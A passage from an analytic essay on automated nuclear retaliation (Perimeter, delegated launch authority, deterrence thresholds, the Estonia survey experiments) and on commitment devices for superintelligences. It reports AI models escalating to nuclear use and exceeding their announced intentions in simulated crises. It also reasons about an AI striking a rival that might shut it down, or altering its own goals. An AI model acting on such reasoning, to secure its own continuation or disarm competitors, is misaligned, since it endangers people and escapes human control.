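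The steel and cement used in the bunker show that Russia values it, but not how it would issue a launch order. For that, the investigators relied on Russian officers, and The Insider lists three publications by them. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who had worked on the upgrade, wrote that the site was preparing Perimeter's automation for trial duty. In 2025 a Colonel Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it was technically capable of carrying out an automatic retaliatory strike.

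Khalin also wrote that the upgraded system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In this Russian usage, an automated system carries out most steps by machine but needs a person to trigger the launch, while an automatic system needs no one. Despite its name, automated retaliation therefore requires what Khalin calls the automatic mode.

Podvig rejected the story's framing, writing that Russia could not have reactivated the Dead Hand because it had never switched it off. A poster that the Dossier Center found gives the history of the unit that runs the Object 1335 bunker. According to the poster, planning began in the 1970s and construction in 1982, and Podvig reads the later entries as proof that the bunker had been operating for some time. He accepts that the upgrade was significant, but says the automatic mode was already available in the 1980s. He also objects to calling the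 project paranoid, since any nuclear power wants a command system that can survive an attack.

Suppose an officer deep in a mountain has orders to send the launch command when a red light comes on. In his reply, Podvig asks whether it matters if the officer turns the key or a wire from the light does it, since the officer has almost no information beyond what the instruments show and has trained for years to follow the procedure.

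This argument is persuasive about an officer who does exactly as trained, but it goes too far as a general claim. An officer, unlike an automatic trigger, might notice that the seismic readings make no sense, or might be unable to go through with the launch. That makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it also slightly weakens deterrence, because a rival can hope that the officer will hesitate.

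Podvig thinks the worrying automation comes much earlier, in the assessment of early-warning data and, in Russia's case, the issuing of the preliminary command. Computers already do much of that assessment in Russia and the United States. Leaders are still alive at that stage, but they have only minutes to decide and may treat the computer's assessment as settled. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are on their way, which makes his concern more serious. If Russia acted on that data without waiting for explosions, it would skip the safest stage of the sequence. Podvig suspects that Russia still follows its old practice of waiting and that the new wording is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

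### Secrecy, and the claim that Perimeter restrained its owners

In *Dr. Strangelove* the American scientist points out that a doomsday machine is useless if its owner keeps it secret. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. ABC News reports that when Thompson described it in 2009 to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey hoped that the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". Belyakov seems to have understood the scientist's point, since his 1985 proposal included notifying the adversary when the automatic system went on.

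Two of Perimeter's builders, Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that the system was meant to restrain leaders in Moscow. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's article in *Wired*, in which Zheleznyakov says the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who fears decapitation has a reason to launch as soon as an alarm sounds. If retaliation is assured even after the leader's death, the leader can wait to find out whether the alarm is real.

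Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is real, *V* the value the leader puts on retaliating against a real attack, *C* the harm from launching on a false alarm, and *r* the chance that retaliation would still happen if the leader waited. Launching at once has an expected value of *qV* − (1 − *q*)*C*, and waiting has an expected value of *qrV*, so launching is better only if *q*(1 − *r*)*V* exceeds (1 − *q*)*C*.

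Suppose *V* and *C* are equal. With no backup, *r* is 0 and the leader launches whenever *q*, the probability that the attack is real, is above 50 per cent. A backup that is 90 per cent reliable raises that threshold to about 91 per cent. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who reported a Soviet satellite alarm as false in 1983, later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50, as Horowitz and colleagues note. A sane leader would set *C* far above *V*, which raises both thresholds, but a reliable backup still favours waiting.

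The argument assumes that *V* is positive. In the two-move game of the first section, retaliating left the victim slightly worse off. A victim with those payoffs would not launch on an alarm either, so it would need no restraint. Perimeter could restrain a leader who wanted revenge, or one who expected a fast strike to destroy weapons the enemy had yet to fire. Likewise, a safe second strike gives a superintelligence a reason to wait only if it wants to retaliate.

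Some historical evidence supports the builders. Burr and Savranskaya report that in the 1960s Soviet military leaders thought a surprise attack would leave them almost unable to retaliate, so they looked for ways to strike pre-emptively. Political leaders later pressed them to make retaliation possible through harder silos and better command systems, including command missiles. This is roughly the effect Zheleznyakov described, since officers who could not rely on a second strike were drawn towards striking first.

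But Perimeter was probably only part of the reason for Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union had adopted its policy of riding out an attack more than ten years before the system entered service, because of geography and missile accuracy. In the early 1980s, as Perimeter was being introduced, the military began moving towards launching while an attack was still under way. Nobody has produced a case in which a Soviet leader waited because of Perimeter, and its builders had an interest in remembering it as a safety device.

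Perimeter's secrecy does not prove that it was meant to calm Soviet leaders. A system with that purpose would not need American attention, but the Soviet Union also kept far less important things secret. According to Podvig, it never tried to explain even the basic principles of its nuclear command to Washington, including the emphasis on delay that might have reassured the Americans.

The arrangement could also do harm, because sending the preliminary command removes one of the system's main safeguards. Leaders may send it fairly readily, since it launches nothing, and Podvig says the threshold for sending it is not prohibitively high. Once it has been sent, an accidental explosion and a communications failure in the same hour could leave a few officers underground to decide whether to launch.

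### What other nuclear states have done

The United States had its own command missiles in the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which kept a few ready to broadcast launch orders from space from the 1960s until 1991. The system relied on people to record the message and launch the missile. From 1961 to 1990, the Air Force also kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general on board who could take over if the ground headquarters were lost.

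The bigger difference was in who could give the order. President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from the president, and later administrations kept versions of the arrangement. Blair called it America's own doomsday machine, one that relied less on technology and more on delegation. He wrote that commanders could order retaliation after nuclear explosions on American soil and loss of contact with national authorities, conditions close to Perimeter's. He dated these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed they continued. The government has not said what is in force now, though the Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) still treats "survivable command authority" as essential to deterrence.

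Delegating launch authority keeps human judgement in the system, and a delegate can recognise a false alarm. But each person given that authority is another who might launch without good reason.

Britain has the simplest arrangement. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, and the navy locks one in a safe aboard each missile submarine. If a commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed and that the prime minister and the chosen deputy are dead, he or she opens the letter. By most accounts, the usual options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an allied navy or to use the commander's own judgement. The navy destroys the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so nobody else learns what they said.

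Because the rival never sees the letter, a prime minister who thinks retaliation after a national catastrophe would be pointless murder can write "do not retaliate" without weakening deterrence. The British method needs only a reasonable fear that the letter orders retaliation, whereas Kahn's machine depends on the rival knowing exactly what will happen. The earlier calculation with *p* suggested that a moderate chance of retaliation may be enough.

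North Korea has made the most explicit public commitment to automatic retaliation. Under a September 2022 law, if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces, it will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. A constitutional amendment a year later added the country's nuclear policy to the constitution and left the clause in place. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership in a war, so the law seems to be a response to the threat of decapitation. The law does not specify that a machine will make the decision. Officers following standing orders could carry out an "automatic" strike, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has sensors good enough to automate the decision.

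North Korea's case fits the point Horowitz and colleagues made in 2019 that insecure nuclear states are more willing to automate. Simply announcing automatic retaliation also gives North Korea some deterrent benefit, even if no such system exists, as long as its enemies are unsure whether it does.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needs a dead hand too. They worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They thought the country might need an artificial intelligence system that could do all this fast enough, with the responses decided beforehand. They returned to the argument in 2024.

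Perimeter is slow on purpose, and it launches nothing until nuclear weapons have exploded. Lowther and McGiffin wanted speed, so their fully automated system would have to act on warning data, the stage at which Podvig considers full automation most dangerous.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He strongly advocated military AI, except in nuclear command and control. In a reply in the same publication, Luke O'Brien also argued against an American dead hand.

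The best reason to agree with them is that the United States does not need to answer within minutes, because its submarines at sea survive whether a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive or five. If the president might die before giving an order, the United States needs a successor or delegate who can give it an hour later. Lowther and McGiffin are right that missiles deter nobody if no one can order them to fire, but that is a reason to build command posts that can survive an attack.

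A second objection, that AI is too unreliable for the job, has held up less well. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine-learning systems were not mature enough to work without human control in nuclear operations. AI has improved greatly since then, but designers still have no real nuclear attacks to test it on. They could simulate millions of attacks and still not know whether the simulations were realistic.

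### Promises to keep a human in control

Several governments have promised not to build what Lowther and McGiffin proposed. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by the United States and China. The American defence act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

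These are still policy statements rather than treaties, and none provides for inspection. Biden left office two months after the meeting in Lima. Russia joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 statement. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the main nuclear powers did not support it. Khalin made the claim about the automatic mode in 2026.

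A promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons also does not clearly cover the software used to warn a president of incoming missiles, and it does not define a human decision. Even under Belyakov's proposal, Soviet leaders would have switched the system on themselves, and a government could say that they had made the decision then. On that reading, Kahn's machine would also be under human control, because people chose its threshold and turned it on. To rule out automated retaliation, a pledge would have to require that someone free to refuse make the decision after the attack.

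## When an automatic response is believed: the conditions for commitment

When a person decides whether to retaliate, a rival can hope that the person will hold back. Automation is supposed to end that hope. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the other side unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. A device that retaliates by itself is an attempt at binding oneself irrevocably. It prevents an attack only if five conditions hold:

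1. The device exists and would work after an attack.
2. The rival knows about it.
3. The owner cannot switch it off in time.
4. The rival learned all this before deciding whether to attack.
5. The rival minds what the payload would do.

### Removing one condition at a time

If a government announces a device it never built and its rival believes the announcement, the bluff works as well as a real device would. North Korea may already benefit from this through its law on automatic retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues expected that some states might merely threaten to automate their launch procedures to coerce others. But a bluff lasts only until the rival discovers it, and a superintelligence would probably be much better at discovering bluffs than Cold War intelligence agencies were.

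A real device cannot deter if nobody has heard of it. The famous example is in *Dr. Strangelove*. After the American general Jack D. Ripper sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without orders, the Soviet ambassador reveals to the president that the Soviets have a doomsday machine, which will explode automatically if a bomb falls or if anyone tries to disarm it. When Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, asks why they kept it secret, the ambassador explains that the premier loves surprises and was going to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday. *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley, 2009), a teaching guide to the film, draws the general lesson that a threat creates no fear until someone communicates it. Perimeter likewise could not have deterred anyone who did not know or suspect that it existed.

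*Dr. Strangelove* is an imperfect example because the American government never chose to attack. General Ripper ordered the attack himself, and since he wanted to force an all-out war, a public announcement of the Soviet doomsday machine might not have stopped him. He was able to give the order because of "Plan R", which let a lower commander retaliate if an attack had cut off Washington. An announcement could still have helped, because a president who knew about the machine would have had a strong reason to cancel that plan. But it would have had to be convincing, since General Turgidson calls the machine "an obvious commie trick" when he hears about it.

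Suppose the rival knows about the device and believes it works, but the owner can cancel it. The device fires thirty minutes after an attack, and the owner needs ten minutes to stop it. After the attack, the owner faces the same choice as the victim in the two-move game, between −100 and −110, and stops the device. The rival foresees this and attacks. If the owner needed thirty minutes and the device fired after ten, the off switch would not weaken deterrence. A rival might therefore try to lengthen the delay before the device fires, or offer terms along with the attack to give the owner a reason to stop it.

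News of the device can also come too late to deter an attack. Schelling considered a rival that has already bound itself to attack but failed to say so in time. If the device's owner then binds itself to retaliate, it only guarantees the worst outcome for both. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Americans learn of the machine only after the bombers have left. They later recall most of the planes, but a missile has destroyed one bomber's radio, so the order never reaches it. An AI system that had released attacking software it could not recall would likewise be unable to stop its attack after learning of the device.

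Finally, the rival may learn of the threat in time and still not care enough about it to be deterred. Schelling distinguished burglars who steal for money, whom a high enough chance of prison will stop, from those who steal for fun, whom no available threat will stop. A cobalt bomb might not deter a superintelligence, because fallout is a poor threat to software. Human leaders can also come to fear a particular harm less. At the end of the film, Strangelove proposes that several hundred thousand people, including the country's leaders, live in deep mines for a century. Leaders who had already prepared such shelters would have had less to fear from the machine.

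### How likely retaliation has to be

None of these conditions needs to be certain. The threshold of about 9 per cent in the two-move game is one case of a general rule. Suppose the rival gains *G* from an unpunished attack and loses *L* from a punished one, with peace worth 0. An attack is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, where *p* is the chance of retaliation. This is less than 0 when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which rearranges to

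*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. Schelling derived the same result as 1/(1 + *X*), setting the gain at 1 and the loss at *X*, since the threshold depends only on their ratio.

| Rival's position | Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Retaliation must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, catastrophic loss | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| The two-move game | 10 | 100 | 9% |
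| A prize as large as the loss | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| A payload it could mostly survive | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Deterrence depends on the rival's own estimate of the chance of retaliation, and it can work even when the rival has considerable doubt. Suppose the rival sees an even chance that the device exists, an even chance that it would survive the attack, and an even chance that the owner would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the rival puts the chance of retaliation at 12.5 per cent, far above a deterrence threshold of 1 per cent. If it puts each of the three at one in four, the result is still 1.6 per cent. At one in five, the result is 0.8 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the rival attacks.

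If the rival is indifferent to the payload, *L* is lower and the threshold is therefore higher. If the device is secret, or the rival learns of it too late, the rival acts on whatever chance of retaliation it expected without the device.

A threshold of 1 per cent is less reassuring for the owner than it looks, because nobody has good statistics on doomsday machines and a rival will attack if it estimates the chance of retaliation at 0.5 per cent rather than 2 per cent. Human leaders may also treat a very small chance as zero. A superintelligence might reason more carefully about small probabilities, but it would have no more past cases to learn from.

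The formula also assumes that the rival loses nothing by staying at peace. If it expects to lose *B*, the threshold rises to (*G* + *B*)/(*G* + *L*). With the same gain of 10 and loss of 990, a rival that expects to lose 490 by waiting will attack unless retaliation is at least 50 per cent likely. A superintelligence would be in roughly that position if it expected a faster-growing competitor to shut it down within a year, or if it thought the competitor was about to strike first. *G* could be larger too, since a system that disarmed its only serious competitor might gain lasting control over everything else. The low thresholds that make nuclear deterrence look easy may therefore not carry over from states to superintelligences.

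### Partial automation and the threat that leaves something to chance

If the threshold is low, a device can deter an attack even if its owner can sometimes stop it. Suppose the rival thinks the owner would switch the device off in time after 95 out of 100 attacks. That leaves a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, which is five times a threshold of 1 per cent. The owner still deters the attack and keeps most of the control it would give up with Kahn's machine.

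The same arithmetic weakens the case for automating retaliation at all. A human leader who might retaliate one time in twenty, out of anger or a sense of duty, deters just as well. Automation helps only if the rival puts the leader's chance of retaliating below the threshold, which could happen because the prize is large or because the rival is nearly certain that the leader would hold back. States have had some deterrence without automation because their leaders are hard to predict. A superintelligence would have much less of this deterrence if its rival knew that it reliably chose whatever was best for it at the time.

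Schelling usually advised threateners to make it certain that they would carry out a threat, but he made an exception for what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", where the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. In a crisis both sides put their forces on alert, and a false alarm or a panicking officer could start a war that neither government wants. An aggressor has to take that risk into account even if it is sure that the other government would never choose war. Schelling compared the Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger of all-out war grew as an invader advanced.

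The 5 per cent chance of retaliation has to come from something the owner does not control, such as a cut cable, a crew that might act on its own, or a random draw built into the device. An off switch in the owner's hand does not provide it, because a rival who is certain that the owner would use the switch puts the probability of retaliation at zero. Lindley regards automation and deliberate uncertainty as the two ways to make suicidal retaliation believable. Lindley's example of uncertainty is delegating launch authority to base commanders, which is also what goes wrong in the film.

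Schelling showed that a smaller chance of retaliation can be better for the owner than certain retaliation. Some threats fail whatever their size, because the rival has unusual preferences, never got the message or can no longer stop. Suppose this happens 5 per cent of the time. Let a successful threat be worth 1 to the owner, an unpunished attack 0, and a punished attack −100.

- Certain retaliation is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so the owner would do better to make no threat.
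- A 2 per cent chance of retaliation is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.85.

If the rival's threshold is 1 per cent, any chance between 1 and 19 per cent stops an ordinary rival and leaves the owner better off than making no threat.

Those payoffs describe a threat to answer a modest provocation with a catastrophe. But in the two-move game, the victim of a first strike has already lost 100 and loses only 10 more by retaliating, so a punished attack is worth −0.1 on Schelling's scale. A threat of certain retaliation is then worth 0.945, and making retaliation less likely gains almost nothing. If retaliation instead releases a universal payload that takes the victim from −100 to −1,000, a punished attack is worth −9. A threat of certain retaliation is then worth 0.5, while a threat with a 2 per cent chance of retaliation is worth about 0.94. Leaving something to chance therefore makes most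 sense for doomsday machines and for threats over smaller stakes, and least sense for an aimed second strike.

A threat that carries only a chance of war also remains credible after a rival defies it. Schelling noted that if the chance of all-out war is one in twenty and the enemy goes ahead, the threatener has nineteen-to-one odds of escaping it. Escaping would not prove the threat was a bluff, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not prove the game is safe. But the risk accumulates with each challenge, and twenty challenges would bring a 64 per cent chance of at least one war.

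Governments have no good way to set the odds that a threat will be carried out. Schelling remarked that a government cannot simply announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that makes the situation harder to control. Software could set the odds exactly, because a program can draw a random number and fire only on certain values. Superintelligences could therefore build a finely adjusted threat more easily than states could, provided the rival could be confident that the draw was not rigged.

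### The Estonia experiments

Schelling's reasoning predicts that an automated threat will be more credible than the same threat under human control. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments on British voters and politicians.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Every participant first read a version in which Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but does not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version with an explicit threat that, at the first sign of missiles or strike aircraft, Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one form of this threat, Putin would make the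 decision. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically when early-warning sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

This confirmation meets several of the five conditions, because participants learn before NATO acts that the device exists and is active. The first study also told them that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study left this out because a real system might have an override, and the omission made it a harder test. The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared with the explicit threat that Putin controlled.

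| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | About 12 points higher | Higher | Almost the same (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the red line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
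| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Making the threat explicit, whether or not the launch was automated, raised the share of participants who thought nuclear use more likely than not from 35 to 56 per cent and reduced support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also worked against Russia's interests, because they made participants see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher defence spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not add significantly to any of these three effects.

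The MPs' answers are the most interesting because politicians would make the decision. Each MP read both explicit threats, in random order. Stating the nuclear threat openly raised their estimate of the chance of nuclear use from 34.3 to 38.5 per cent, but automating it added only about half a percentage point. Yet they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons. Because nobody can bargain with a computer, MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could point to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system.

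Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The effect on willingness was also modest, at 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. The 9-point figure comes from reducing that scale to a choice between supporting and not supporting. With 117 participants, a result of that size could easily change in a repeat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, still argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The results from the public samples support that claim better than the results from the MPs do.

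The MPs' estimates are also hard to reconcile with the threshold. By the formula, an MP who put the chance of nuclear use at 39 per cent and still wanted to cross the line must have valued defending Estonia at more than 64 per cent of the loss from a nuclear attack. Some may have, given what abandoning an ally would do to NATO. But people often give a percentage in a survey without basing their decisions on it.

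Russia's threat in the scenario was also offensive, since it was meant to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate after a first strike is already more believable, so automating it adds less credibility. Putin also remains alive and in command throughout the scenario, so the experiments concern a leader's willingness to carry out a threat and do not address decapitation strikes.

### From British voters to AI systems

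These were human beliefs about a machine that a human had switched on. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes this limitation and studies how AI models behave. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and the successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

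This is weak evidence against automated retaliation, because the game left out the features that are supposed to make it work. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could bind itself first and let the other respond. Each player announced an intention that it was free to ignore. Claude exceeded its announced intention 70 per cent of the time at middle levels of escalation. Opponents who discounted such announcements behaved as the theory predicts.

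Payne's results show that being predictable is not enough. Opponents rated GPT-5.2 highly credible more often than they did the other models, but in games without a deadline they expected it to show restraint and took advantage of that. Payne also reports that two copies of Claude that found each other credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and he concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 that also found each other credible played for 40 turns, and he ran only one game with each of these pairings.

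AI models given a survey like the one the MPs took might not answer consistently. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put the same questions to eight models five times each. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). The British answers may likewise reflect views of Putin as well as views of automation.

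A rival that asked an inconsistent model only once what it would do would learn little about the chance of retaliation. But the inconsistency could itself act as a threat that leaves something to chance. Gemini, the model most inclined to use nuclear weapons, chose them in 1.9 per cent of its answers. If a model with launch authority behaved that way after an attack, its chance of retaliating would exceed a threshold of 1 per cent even though nobody had designed it to. This would also be a terrible way to deter attacks, since most of the crises in the test did not call for nuclear retaliation.

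Little of the evidence from the MPs carries over to superintelligences. A superintelligence would not have to justify a retreat to voters. It might be unsure about an unfamiliar machine, but less so as it learned how the machine worked. Schelling's original argument, that a device removes the risk of a human leader hesitating at the last moment, could carry over. But if the device's owner is itself an AI system, the rival is comparing two pieces of software, and the device adds credibility only if the rival thinks the owner would be more likely than the device to hold back.

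## Whether an agent that can bind its own choices needs a machine

Whether a superintelligence would hold back after an attack depends on how it makes decisions. If it always picks the action with the best consequences from that moment on, it has the same problem as the victim in the two-move game. If it can decide beforehand what it will do and then follow through, it can commit itself without a machine. In the 1980s, philosophers argued about whether a rational agent could do this, and nuclear retaliation was a main example.

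### Gauthier and Lewis

Gregory Kavka posed the problem in 1978. A country that only wants to minimise harm can probably prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating just adds to the harm. Bluffing would not work, because Kavka assumes that the enemy would see through it.

Suppose that in the two-move game a sincere intention to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Forming the intention then has an expected payoff of 0.01 × −110 = −1.1, compared with −100 for not forming it. But once an attack has happened, retaliating gives −110 and not retaliating gives −100.

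David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliating would be rational all the same. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent does what best serves its aims, and adopting the intention to retaliate does that.
2. Nobody can rationally intend an act that it would be irrational to perform.
3. Since the intention is rational, the act must be rational too, provided the agent faces the situation it foresaw when it formed the intention.

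David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two actions, each to be judged on its own merits. In Kavka's case, "the first is right and the second is wrong." Lewis considered this consistent, though he thought it sad that the right action might cause the wrong one. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) sided with Gauthier on the parallel moral question.

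An agent that reasons as Gauthier proposed needs no machine, because it will choose to retaliate. An agent that agrees with Lewis will think retaliation wrong once it has been attacked, so it needs something that makes it retaliate anyway.

Mark Vorobej found a weakness in Gauthier's argument, and MacIntosh develops the objection. If the agent should have whatever disposition serves it best, it should reconsider after the attack, when the best disposition is not to retaliate. The enemy can foresee this. Gauthier could answer that the disposition is irrevocable, but MacIntosh observes that such dispositions are "like doomsday machines, but in people's heads", and doubts that retaliation would then be a free choice. Whether the choice is free matters for a theory of rationality but hardly at all for deterrence, since the enemy cares only about what will happen. MacIntosh's own solution is that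 a rational agent would change its preferences so that it wanted to retaliate.

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence. He now argued that when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was a mistake. Carrying it out is rational only if the agent still ends up better off than if it had never adopted the policy behind the threat. A firm that punishes price-cutting can pass this test, because the policy's benefits may outweigh the cost of one price war. An "apocalyptic threat" cannot pass, because it brings utter disaster on its maker if it fails, so a rational agent cannot sincerely make one.

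An aimed second strike passes Gauthier's later test more easily than a doomsday machine does. Suppose that without a policy of retaliation, the rival would have attacked at once, leaving the victim with −100. With the policy, the victim has some years of peace before the rival attacks, then retaliates and ends with −110. Retaliating passes the test if those years were worth more than 10. If the victim instead ends with −1,000 because a doomsday machine's payload harms everyone, the years of peace would have to be worth more than 900.

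Lewis also thought that real nuclear deterrence did not raise the paradox. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, how many weapons the enemy had yet to fire, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Retaliation might be the best gamble available, and Lewis thought that the intention to retaliate only when it was right provided "deterrence galore." This argument depends on the president's ignorance, so it may be weaker for a superintelligence. The better a superintelligence can estimate the effects of retaliation, the more often it will know that retaliating would achieve nothing. A badly damaged system, though, might know as little about its situation as Lewis's president.

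### Two programs that read each other

Kavka's country has to convince an enemy that cannot see its intentions. Software might be able to show its intentions to an opponent. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one. Others had sketched the idea earlier, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces it to 1984.

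Tennenholtz's first example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if one switches to another program, the other player's program defects.

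The retaliation game needs only two short programs:

- **Victim:** If attacked, retaliate. Otherwise, do nothing.
- **Rival:** Read the victim's program. If it would retaliate, keep the peace. Otherwise, attack.

The table shows what happens when either player submits something else.

| Victim's program | Rival's program | Rival's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate if attacked | Attack only if the victim would not retaliate | 0 | 0 |
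| Never retaliate | Attack only if the victim would not retaliate | +10 | −100 |
| Retaliate if attacked | Always attack | −100 | −110 |
| Never retaliate | Always attack | +10 | −100 |

The programs in the top row form an equilibrium. The victim would lose 100 by switching to "never retaliate", and the rival would lose 100 by switching to "always attack". The retaliation rule is part of the victim, so no separate device is involved.

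The bottom row is also an equilibrium. Against a rival that always attacks, the victim would get −110 instead of −100 by switching to retaliation. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Here that minimum is 0 for the rival and −100 for the victim, so readable programs make peace through deterrence possible, but an unanswered attack is also an equilibrium.

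Tennenholtz's test for identical text is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program written in C++ would defect against its counterpart in Python. Later programs look for proofs instead. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of such programs into a form that a computer can check.

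All these results assume that the submitted program is the one that acts. Duclaux and colleagues define programs as mutually transparent commitment devices, and they include model weights and national constitutions in this category. The theory therefore shows what follows if an agent has bound itself and others can see that it has, but does not explain how an agent binds itself.

### Choosing a policy instead of an action

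Under some decision theories, an agent would bind itself by reasoning alone. The best known is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in the mind of anyone who predicts the agent.

In their example, a predictor fills two transparent boxes. One always holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent, on seeing the million, to take only that box. An agent that sees the million could take both boxes and gain an extra $1,000. Under functional decision theory, it should take only the million, because an agent that would take both will probably never see the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that would take one box gets about $990,000 on average,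 and an agent that would take both gets about $11,000.

An agent under attack can reason similarly. Retaliating now leaves it worse off, but if it were the kind of agent that held back, the rival would have been more likely to attack. Under updateless decision theory, a close relative, the agent reaches the same result by following the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment" and notes that it works better the more accurately the agent's opponent predicts its behavior.

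The two-move game gives a rough idea of how accurately the rival has to read the victim for willingness to retaliate to be the better choice. Suppose the rival attacks whenever it reads the victim as unwilling to retaliate, and reads correctly with probability *a*. A victim that would retaliate is attacked only when the rival misreads it, so it expects −110(1 − *a*). A victim that would not retaliate expects −100*a*. With an ordinary second strike, being willing to retaliate is therefore better when *a* is above 110/210, or about 52 per cent. With a doomsday threat, whose universal payload takes the victim to −1,000, *a* has to exceed about 91 per cent.

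The same theories can also imply that an agent should ignore threats. If blackmailers can predict that an agent will never give in, they gain nothing by threatening it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AGI could deter blackmail by publicly changing its goals so that giving in would greatly reduce its utility. The paper adds that blackmail is hard to define, and that such an AGI might still want to be able to bribe some of its enemies.

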